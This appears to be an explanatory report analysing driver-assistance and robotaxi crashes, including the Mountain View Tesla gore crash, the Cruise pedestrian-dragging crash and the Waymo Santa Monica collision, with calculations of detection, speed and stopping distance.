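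The biggest difficulty is that the software lost the car only intermittently, while a crash requires it to miss the car for a sustained period. Suppose a light flashes 1.3 times a second and the detector loses the vehicle for one continuous fifth of each cycle. Each 0.77-second cycle would then include a gap of about 0.15 seconds and about 0.62 seconds of good detection. Over the 8 seconds for which the average scene was visible, the system would get about ten periods of good detection.

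The effect of the flashes depends on how long the system must detect an obstacle without interruption before confirming it. If it requires half a second, the flashes delay confirmation by at most about 0.65 seconds, or 20 metres at 70 mph. If it requires a full second, it never confirms the obstacle. Tesla's rule is not public, so flashing lights could have had no effect, a decisive effect, or something in between.

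The stationary vehicle is currently the better-supported explanation, with evidence from crash recordings, including those from Culver City. The light is a plausible additional triggering condition at night. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved in the research, called it "sound" in the WIRED article. However, the published evidence for the effect seems to come from a single research group, and the researchers ask carmakers in the preprint to check the findings on their own systems.

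### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

Robotaxis have mostly caused a different problem for emergency crews by getting in their way. On 11 March 2023, a fire truck returning from a call in San Francisco found two cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocking a one-way street, according to an incident report by the San Francisco Fire Department (2023). Double-parked cars had already narrowed the road. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid driverless service citywide. San Francisco asked for a stay, noting that the commission had acknowledged that the cars interfered with emergency crews.

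One week after the commission's decision, on the night of 17 August, a fire truck hit a Cruise car carrying a passenger at the junction of Turk and Polk streets. Fortune (2023) reported that the car had entered on a green light and that the truck was responding to an emergency with its lights and siren on. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. A firefighter at the scene said the car had failed to yield, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured*.

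According to Cruise, the car detected the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, but buildings hid the truck until it was very close to the junction. Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco* quotes the company as saying that the car identified the truck "almost immediately as it came into view". Cruise said the truck's path was harder to predict because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light. By the company's account, the car detected the risk of a collision and braked, but could not avoid the crash.

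These statements come from Cruise, which had an interest in showing that its sensors had worked. If they are accurate, flashing lights did not prevent detection. The triggering condition was an emergency vehicle approaching in an unexpected lane from behind buildings, which delayed its detection. The condition also affected path prediction.

The siren was the only early warning, and it could not show exactly where the truck was or which lane it would use. A cautious driver who hears a siren near a blind junction slows down before seeing the emergency vehicle. InsideEVs reported that Cruise later updated its software so that its cars slow down when they detect a siren. This suggests that the earlier software did not reliably do so, which would be an insufficiency of specification.

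## How do worn lane markings lead a car into a barrier?

Lane-keeping systems steer mainly by the painted lines on either side of the car. Where a lane forks and one of the lines has faded, the software can mistake the gore area, the triangle of road between the two branches, for a lane. A barrier often stands at its far end. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into a gore area and hit the end of a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The car had left its lane before the impact, unlike in the Culver City and Philadelphia crashes, where the obstacle was in the car's own lane.

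### From paint to steering

A typical lane-keeping system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It searches the camera image for markings, which appear as long, thin strips brighter than the road.
2. It fits a smooth curve to each strip, which bridges the gaps between dashes and short worn patches.
3. It decides which two curves are the edges of the car's own lane and calculates a path between them.
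4. It turns the steering wheel to bring the car onto that path.

If the left edge of the lane is at sideways position *L* and the right edge at *R*, the centre is at (*L* + *R*)/2. When the software can find only the left edge, it can assume a normal lane width *w* and aim for *L* + *w*/2. This keeps the car going where paint is missing, but it doubles the effect of an error in the left edge. If the software picks a line one metre too far left, the path moves a full metre, compared with half a metre when the right edge is also in use.

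The car can also follow the vehicle ahead, especially when dense traffic hides the lines, but that vehicle may be changing lanes. A detailed map can show that a fork is coming, but only if it is up to date and the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane.

Tesla's Autosteer used the lane markings and the vehicle directly in front to steer, normally aiming for the centre of the lane, according to the NTSB's 2020 report on the crash. If its sensors did not provide adequate data, it displayed a message that it was temporarily unavailable.

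### How a gore comes to look like a lane

The Tesla was travelling south in the carpool lane of US Highway 101. A single solid white line separated this lane from the carpool exit lane for State Route 85 on its left. At the fork, the line split in two. The left branch followed the exit lane, and the right branch became the left edge of the Tesla's lane. The gore between the branches was unmarked and 630 feet (192 metres) long, and it widened to about 17.5 feet (5.3 metres) at the barrier.

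The diagram shows the road in cross-section, looking forward. Each character represents about one foot of width, a vertical bar marks a clear line, and a colon marks the worn line. The lanes are assumed to be 12 feet wide and the gore to widen evenly.

```
At the fork         |    exit    |  carpool   |
70 feet past it     |    exit    |  :  carpool   |
255 feet past it    |    exit    | gore  :  carpool   |
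630 feet past it    |    exit    |     barrier     |  carpool   |
```

The right branch was worn for the first half of the gore. If the software misses it, the nearest line on the car's left is the clear left branch, and the calculated path bends towards the exit. Once the car is inside the gore, the error can persist because the right branch is clear again in the second half but is now on the car's right. The car then has a line on each side, as it would in a real lane.

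Uneven wear may be more dangerous than even wear because the software can follow one clear line with confidence, whereas it might report that it cannot find a lane if both lines are equally faint.

### The last seven seconds

The NTSB recovered the car's own log. The table gives its readings, with distances that investigators calculated from the speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact (feet) | Vehicle ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
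|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 64.2 | 654 | 84 | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 560 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 466 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 375 | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 62.4 | 284 | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 190 | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 92 | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | – | – |

Autosteer turned the Tesla left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 70 feet after the fork. The car was then still tracking a sedan 82 feet ahead. Dashcam video from an oncoming vehicle showed that the sedan stayed in the carpool lane, so the Tesla steered away from a vehicle that was following the correct path.

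Two seconds later, the Tesla was roughly centred in the gore and was no longer following the sedan. The gore was about 7 feet wide there, so the car was about 9.5 feet to the left of its proper position. If the software had only mistaken the left branch for the lane's left edge, the midpoint would have moved just 3.5 feet, half the gore's width. It had probably stopped using the lane's true right edge as well.

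With no vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph, as the cruise control in the Culver City Tesla had. Because of this acceleration, the Mountain View car hit the barrier with about 31 percent more energy than if it had stayed at 61.9 mph.

Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated. The NTSB concluded that they were "not designed to, and did not" detect the crash attenuator, the crushable cushion in front of the barrier. Such systems also tend to filter out radar returns from fixed roadside equipment. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle-shaped targets and speeds up to 45 mph.

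The car was 58 metres from the attenuator 1.9 seconds before impact and had enough room to stop, since an emergency stop at 8 m/s² from 65.3 mph takes 53 metres.

### The driver

The driver did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. A game was open in the foreground on his phone, which had transferred an average of 204 kilobytes a minute over the last 11.5 minutes, a rate consistent with online play. It is unclear from the records whether he was holding the phone, but the NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

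Autopilot had displayed two hands-on-wheel alerts earlier in the trip, one of which escalated to a sound, but it gave none in the last 15 minutes. In these conditions, the software gave its first alert only after three minutes, but the car was heading for the barrier for only about six seconds. Autopilot also did not warn the driver when it steered into the gore.

### Was the worn line the cause?

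Worn lane markings are the best-supported explanation for the steering, but investigators could not establish its exact cause. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. This fits the wear that investigators filmed four days later, but it is the manufacturer's inference and can't be checked against the published log, which contains no camera images or lane predictions.

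Sunlight may have contributed. The sun was about 6 degrees left of the camera's line of view and 26.5 degrees above the horizon. When investigators drove past at about the same time of day, they noticed minor glare but could see the lines easily. Glare may affect a camera more than an eye, and the NTSB said it could not determine the effect with certainty. The car had apparently steered left near the same fork on at least two earlier mornings, which suggests a repeatable weakness. But those drives were on the same commute at a similar hour, so they do not separate the effect of the paint from that of the sun.

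The NTSB attributed the steering to the software's limited ability to stay in the correct lane. Under ISO 21448, this is a performance insufficiency, while the collision avoidance system's inability to recognise a barrier is an insufficiency of specification. Unlike in Tempe and the two trailer crashes, the agency listed the system's behaviour first in its probable cause statement, before the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot.

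Tesla had released a software update on 14 March that was meant partly to improve how its cars recognised faded markings. Thirteen attempts to send it to this car failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB did not know whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash.

### The damaged attenuator

A working attenuator could have made the crash survivable, though it would not have kept the car in its lane. On 12 March, a Toyota Prius had crushed the same attenuator at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived.

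The highway patrol did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transportation department, whose workers found it eight days later. They put out cones and a plastic barricade but did not replace the attenuator until 26 March, three days after the Tesla crash. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

### What makes a line hard for a camera to find

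Contrast is the difference in brightness between the line and the road, divided by the brightness of the road. Suppose fresh paint is three times as bright as dark asphalt, which gives a contrast of 2. If traffic wears away 70 percent of the paint, the line's average brightness falls to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 times that of the road, and the contrast falls to 0.6. On pale concrete, where fresh paint might be only 1.5 times as bright as the road, the same wear reduces the contrast from 0.5 to 0.15.

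The wider a lane line is, the more pixels it covers in the camera image. The lines at Mountain View were 8 inches (20 cm) wide. A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view would record such a line as about 6 pixels wide at 50 metres and 3 pixels at 100 metres. A line half as wide would cover about 3 pixels at 50 metres and 1.5 at 100 metres. A narrow, worn line can therefore disappear at a distance but still be obvious close to the car, which leaves the software less time to detect that a lane is dividing.

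At night, a marking has to reflect headlight beams back towards the car, a property called retroreflectivity. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019), a paper on lane-departure warning in continuous rain at night, explains that water interferes with this because it bends light differently from air. According to the paper, a conventional marking under water sends much of the light away from the camera, which lowers the contrast between the marking and the road, especially at longer viewing distances. Headlights or a low sun can also lower the contrast by brightening the wet road surface.

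Removed lines can cause the opposite error, because grinding off an old line can leave a pale or shiny scar that the software may accept as a marking. Restoring the contrast of the correct line then helps only if the software can also reject the scar.

### What the US manual asks for

The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), 11th Edition (2023), sets national rules for road signs and markings. It requires agencies, with some exceptions, to use a method designed to keep the retroreflectivity of lines that run along the road at or above 50 mcd/m²/lx where the speed limit is at least 35 mph. It recommends 100 mcd/m²/lx for the fastest roads. This unit measures how bright a line appears for a given amount of headlight illumination.

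These figures apply to dry roads lit by headlights, so they would not have measured how visible the faded line at Mountain View was in morning sunlight. The rule also requires only a maintenance method, which does not guarantee that every line meets the minimum on a given day.

The 2023 manual also has a part on automated vehicles. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024), which adapts the federal text, lists measures for markings that include:

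- chevrons in exit gores, to distinguish them from travel lanes
- contrast markings on light-coloured pavement
- broken lines with uniform dashes and gaps
- raised markers only as a supplement to painted lines.

The provisions are not binding. TxDOT's *TMUTCD 2025* (2025), the Texas edition, states that this part does not require agencies to use them.

Caltrans added chevrons at the Mountain View site in July 2018, after the crash. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would not have affected the software installed in the car, though they might help newer versions. The agency concluded that the lack of chevrons probably did not contribute to the crash, but this conclusion did not cover the worn edge line.

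### The Xiaomi crash at a roadworks diversion

Roadworks can make the original lane the wrong one to follow even when its lines are in good condition. At about 10:44 pm on 29 March 2025, an SU7 electric car made by the Chinese company Xiaomi hit a concrete divider on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province, according to a company statement reported in Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025). Three university students died.

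The technical account comes from log data that Xiaomi published. The car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can also change lanes and take ramps. Barriers had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the opposite side of the road. According to CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025), Xiaomi said that the system detected an obstacle, issued an alert and began to slow the car before the driver took over. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had issued earlier alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel.

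KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second of the obstacle warning, and that the car hit the barrier about three seconds later at 97 km/h.

If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h in the last three seconds, it was roughly 89 metres from the barrier when the driver took over. An emergency stop from 116 km/h takes 65 metres at 8 m/s². That left the driver 24 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to understand the scene and begin full braking. The warning came up to a second earlier, when the car was at most about 120 metres away. That was enough for an emergency stop, but ordinary braking at 3 m/s² would have needed 173 metres.

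Xiaomi's system detected the obstacle, so this failure differed from the one at Mountain View. The best-supported triggering condition is a closed lane at a night-time diversion, which the system recognised late. Old lane lines may have continued towards the barrier, or the system may have relied on a map that did not include the roadworks, but Xiaomi's published account does not confirm either explanation. Gizmochina (2025) reports that this version of the car used a camera-based system without lidar, a sensor that might have located the barrier earlier.

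In the days after the crash, Shen reported for the Chinese news site Jiemian that the authorities in Tongling had set up a special investigation team. The speeds and intervals above come from the company, not that team.

### Who should make the lines readable?

One argument for making road agencies responsible for keeping lane markings clear is that many people benefit. About 245,000 vehicles a day used the Mountain View stretch, and a clear edge line helps human drivers as well as cameras. Human drivers needed help there too, since vehicles had damaged that attenuator at least 12 times between January 2006 and the Tesla crash. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the condition and uniformity of signs affect how well driving systems perform.

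But an agency cannot know how a particular car's software will process its markings. Tesla's answer about chevrons shows that paint that doesn't help one software version could help the next. Maintenance is also slow. Caltrans took two weeks to learn of and replace a crushed attenuator, a far more obvious hazard than a faded line. The correct path through roadworks can also change overnight.

The stronger case is for requiring the system to cope with roads as they are. Investigators could easily see the lines at Mountain View, and the car had other evidence that its path was wrong. The vehicle ahead had gone straight on. The supposed lane had started with no width, and by the diagram's geometry it did not reach 11.5 feet, the width of the narrowest real lane there, until about 2.2 seconds before impact. Even without better paint, software could alert the driver and stop accelerating when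 it detects such contradictions, although it would have to do so without raising false alarms at every junction.

Tesla made drivers responsible for avoiding roads with poor lane markings. Before enabling Autosteer, drivers had to accept a warning not to use it on highways where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", yet the software could operate on any road where it detected lane markings. The company told the NTSB that limits on the operating domain did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. But even a driver who notices a worn line cannot tell from the road which line the software is following until the car begins to turn.

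## What did robotaxis miss when they struck pedestrians?

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Its software had tracked her correctly until the human-driven car hit her, but then lost track of her and misjudged her position when the robotaxi hit her. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind an SUV. Waymo says its car detected her immediately. If so, the remaining question is whether the car was going too fast for a street where parked or queuing cars could hide children.

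### San Francisco: tracked for 35 seconds, then lost

The most detailed account of the San Francisco crash is a root cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and staff, and found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions. His analysis reinterprets the same documents, so it is not independent evidence.

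At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then stepped into that crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table combines Exponent's and Koopman's timelines.

| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Pedestrian | Cruise car |
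|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | – | Walking near the junction | Lidar detects her, software labels her correctly |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane, keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | Leaves the Cruise car's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | Pauses in the Nissan's lane | Moves slightly right within its lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its path |
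| −2.0 | 17.6 | Tumbling over the Nissan | Tracking becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | Lands in the Cruise car's lane | Does not react |
| −0.41 | – | On the road ahead | Predicts a collision with an unidentified object |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | On the road ahead | Commands braking and steering to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
| +1.78 | 0 | Under the car | Stops |
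| +1.83 | Up to 7.7 | Under the car | Starts to pull over |
| +8.8 | 0 | Under the car | Stops for good |

The Cruise car's detection, labelling and tracking had all worked until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The first failure was in prediction and planning. The software forecast paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, those paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked each path only for conflict with the robotaxi's route. Exponent found that the software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, so it had no forecast of where she might go afterwards.

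The software then failed to track the woman consistently as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. It detected her only intermittently, and last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The car braked because it detected "occupied space" on the road ahead. Cruise had programmed the software to treat an unidentified object as a possible person. This was safer than the rule in Uber's Tempe car, which ignored such objects unless they were directly in its path.

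### Half a second of delay

Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of the pedestrian if it had requested braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It requested braking 0.53 seconds after she landed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) to NHTSA says that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", but the braking took only 0.5 mph off the car's speed before impact, and almost all of the hard braking came afterwards.

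Exponent's figures allow an estimate of how much a slightly faster response would have helped, which Exponent did not calculate. When the pedestrian landed, the car was 6.55 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) at 7 m/s² takes 8.2²/(2 × 7) = 4.8 metres. The car would cover the remaining 1.7 metres in about 0.2 seconds, so the brakes would have had to take hold within that time for it to stop before impact. On these assumptions, a braking request at 0.41 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision, would have reduced the impact speed from 18.6 mph to between 15 and 16 mph.

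The car could have stopped completely only if its software had decided to brake the instant the pedestrian landed. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that a real system may need some time to decide, and links this delay to the trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding braking for false alarms.

The car had a much better opportunity earlier, when it had 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to recognise the danger before the last moment for braking. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her "even if the ADS had reacted" to the first collision. Unless the redacted pages contain a reason, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping-distance calculation.

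### Would a human driver have stopped?

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. That comes to at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts.

As in the Tempe calculation, adding the two times overstates the time a driver needed to stop, because a car covers less ground while it brakes. Stopping from 17.6 mph in 1.15 seconds takes about 4.5 metres, which the car would cover in 0.6 seconds without braking. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded within about 2.3 seconds could therefore have stopped in time. That is within Exponent's range, but only the quicker drivers would have responded that fast. Exponent points out that other drivers might have missed the first collision because of glare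 or the windscreen pillar, or might not have expected her to land in their lane.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi should not have been going so fast. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane and kept accelerating after that, although California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down or take other care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The Nissan's driver accelerated too, so this was not unique to the software. The robotaxi was still about 40 metres from the point of impact when the pedestrian left its lane.

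Even so, the car's extra speed used up most of the time it had to respond. If the car had held 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, and would have needed only 2.6 metres of braking to stop. The software and brakes would have had 1.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.2. The calculation assumes that the Nissan and the pedestrian would have moved exactly as they did, but it supports Koopman's view that the car's speed mattered as well as its reactions.

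### Why the car pulled over with her underneath

After a collision, Cruise's software could either keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic. Cruise told NHTSA that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. The aim was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash.

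The system used its tracking data from just before contact to locate the impact. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track was inaccurate, and the system registered her as beside the car when she was in front of it.

The side impact alone should not have made the car move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat it as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

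Exponent concluded that the failure to classify her consistently had not contributed to this decision. After a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. It therefore put her in the right category but had her position wrong, so a better classifier alone would not have prevented the dragging.

The car's sensors still picked up evidence that someone was underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left side camera from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suggests that its training data had not included legs sticking out from under a car. The left front wheel also ran over her 0.23 seconds after the impact, which triggered the anti-lock brakes. A wheel slipped 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was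 resisting the car's movement.

Eventually the left rear wheel was rotating so differently from the others that the software diagnosed a problem with the vehicle and stopped it. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The pedestrian's body had caused the wheel slip, but the software still had not recognised that she was there.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before pulling over, because it had just hit something that its software treated as a person.

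The Quinn Emanuel report says the accident would never have happened "but for a human hit-and-run driver", but adds that the driver's role is only part of what happened. The Nissan put the pedestrian in the robotaxi's lane, but that does not explain why the robotaxi moved again after stopping. Koopman and Exponent, a consultant the company had hired, agree on this point. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is the clearest way in which the robotaxi did worse than a human driver.

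The crash therefore had two triggering conditions. The first was a pedestrian thrown sideways by a collision in the next lane. This condition revealed a gap in what the planner considered (probably an insufficiency of specification) and a performance insufficiency in tracking. The second was a person lying low against the front of the car, where the lidars could barely detect her. This condition showed that the system relied on tracking data that were least dependable just before contact.

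The space under a car may have mattered in another case. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that a Waymo car killed a cat in San Francisco in late 2025. Video showed the cat under the stopped car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car then pulled away. The article does not establish whether the car's sensors had detected the cat or the woman.

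### Santa Monica: a queue or a double-parked SUV?

The fullest official account of the Santa Monica collision is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am, a Waymo Jaguar dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned left to head north on 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front struck her near the right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

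Earlier accounts described the scene differently. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the collision, says the child ran from behind a "double parked SUV". Waymo referred to "a tall SUV" in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The NTSB's account is probably the most reliable, since the agency had video from both a school security camera and the car. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026, and the agency had not determined a probable cause.

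In every account, a large stationary vehicle hid the child, but the accounts differ on what an approaching driver could have inferred from the scene. A double-parked SUV blocks the view, while a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time also suggests that children may be getting out. NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings.

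### One mile per hour

Waymo said in a statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The NTSB has confirmed the approach speed but has not published an impact speed.

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. This car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 289 − 36 = 253. If it had started braking at the same point and equally hard from √253 = 15.9 mph, it would have stopped just as it reached the child. From 15 mph, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare, or roughly 0.4 metres if it braked at 7 m/s².

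The benefit of a slower approach would probably have been somewhat larger, because the car would also have travelled less distance before the brakes took effect. The girl had come from the car's left and was nearly past its right-hand corner when it hit her, so a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. The NTSB does not give the car's speed in that zone. The car could have obeyed the lower limit and still reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating at about 1 m/s² after leaving the zone. NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to the posted limits, among other questions.

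Earlier braking would have had the same effect as a lower speed. The car needed about half a metre more to stop from 17 mph, so braking about 0.07 seconds earlier would have been enough. Waymo says its technology "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge, but "immediately" is not precise enough to rule out a delay of less than a tenth of a second. Ruling that out would require a log of when the car first detected her and when it requested braking, and the NTSB's account includes neither time.

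If Waymo's description is accurate, though, better detection would have helped very little, because neither cameras nor lidar can detect a child through a Suburban. The triggering condition would then be a child hidden by a stopped vehicle, and the weakness would be in planning. The software could have driven slowly enough to stop if a hidden child appeared. Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on how likely a child was to run out, and the surroundings suggested that this was more likely there than on an ordinary street.

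### The attentive driver at 14 mph

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that driver was also approaching at 17 mph, slowing to 14 mph would have taken (289 − 196)/253 = 37 percent of the distance over which the Waymo car braked. If both braked at 7 m/s², the human would have started braking about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, later than the car.

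A computer could plausibly brake 0.3 seconds sooner than a human driver, and the real gap may be larger. Exponent used 1.1 to 1.6 seconds as a typical response time for expected hazards, so a driver at the fast end of that range would brake 0.3 seconds after the Waymo car only if the car had taken 0.8 seconds. If the claim is right, the difference in impact speed also matters for injuries, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

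The comparison is weaker on approach speed. The statement, as Blad quotes it, does not give the modelled driver's speed, but "this same situation" seems to mean the same 17 mph. A driver who had noticed the queue and the children might already have slowed down. If that driver braked as late as the modelled one, however, they would have had to be going only about √93 = 9.6 mph to stop within the same braking distance, or slightly faster because a slower car covers less ground during the reaction time. The robotaxi needed to be only about 1 mph slower to stop in time, a much smaller reduction.

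Waymo's figure is thus reasonable evidence that its car braked sooner than a person would have, but not that the car was travelling at a suitable speed beforehand. The peer review Waymo cites concerns the model, which the company itself applied to this collision.

After the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services, and the Cruise car had moved before anyone could advise it. The Waymo car faced an easier test, because the child had walked clear and the car did not have to detect a person underneath it.

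## Why did robotaxis misjudge school buses, towed trucks and poles?

Robotaxis have hit a bus, a towed pickup and a utility pole that they had detected, because their software misjudged how the object would move or how serious a collision would be. Waymo's cars have also stopped for school buses, as the law requires, and then driven past them while children were getting on or off. In one such case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, the car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker answered incorrectly.

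Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle or its software. Manufacturers can describe their own systems too favorably in these reports, as Cruise did when it claimed aggressive braking in the San Francisco dragging crash. But they often identify the system's mistaken inference, which would be hard for an outsider to work out from the damage.

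| Object | What the software got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus, San Francisco, 23 March 2023 | Predicted that the bus would keep moving forward | A Cruise car hit its rear |
| Pickup on tow, Phoenix, 11 December 2023 | Mispredicted the pickup's path | Two Waymo cars hit it, minutes apart |
| Wooden utility pole, Phoenix, 21 May 2024 | Gave the pole a low damage score | A Waymo car hit it while pulling over |
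| Chains and gates, December 2022 to December 2024 | Either the detection or the response to it | 16 collisions involving Waymo cars, no injuries |

### The bus with a hidden front section

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) says a Cruise car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

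Keeping track of a hidden object is normally good design, since a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite weakness, because it stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Cruise's software seems to have given more weight to its forecast for the front section of the bus, which it could no longer detect, than to the slowing of the rear section directly ahead. The two sections are joined, so if the rear was slowing, the front had to be slowing too.

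A rough example shows how long such an error has to last to cause a crash. Suppose a car follows a bus at 20 mph with a gap of 10 metres. The bus brakes at 2 m/s², and the car can brake at 7 m/s². If the car starts braking *T* seconds after the bus, the gap shrinks by 1.4*T*² metres before the car has slowed to the bus's speed. The car therefore hits the bus if it starts braking more than about 2.7 seconds after the bus does.

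### The pickup that did not move the way it pointed

In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crash to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion.

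Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point, or directly opposite when reversing, and prediction software can use this to forecast their paths. The pickup instead moved at an angle to the direction it pointed, and never lined up behind the tow truck, because its rearmost wheels were turned. Those were presumably its front wheels, which can steer. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, called this a "persistent orientation mismatch", according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

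A vehicle travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and pointing 15 degrees away from the lane would normally move 11.2 × sin 15° = 2.9 metres sideways each second. Software that relied on the vehicle's heading could predict that it would soon be out of the way, but the towed pickup kept its position in the lane. This is only one possible error, because Waymo has not said which way its forecast was wrong.

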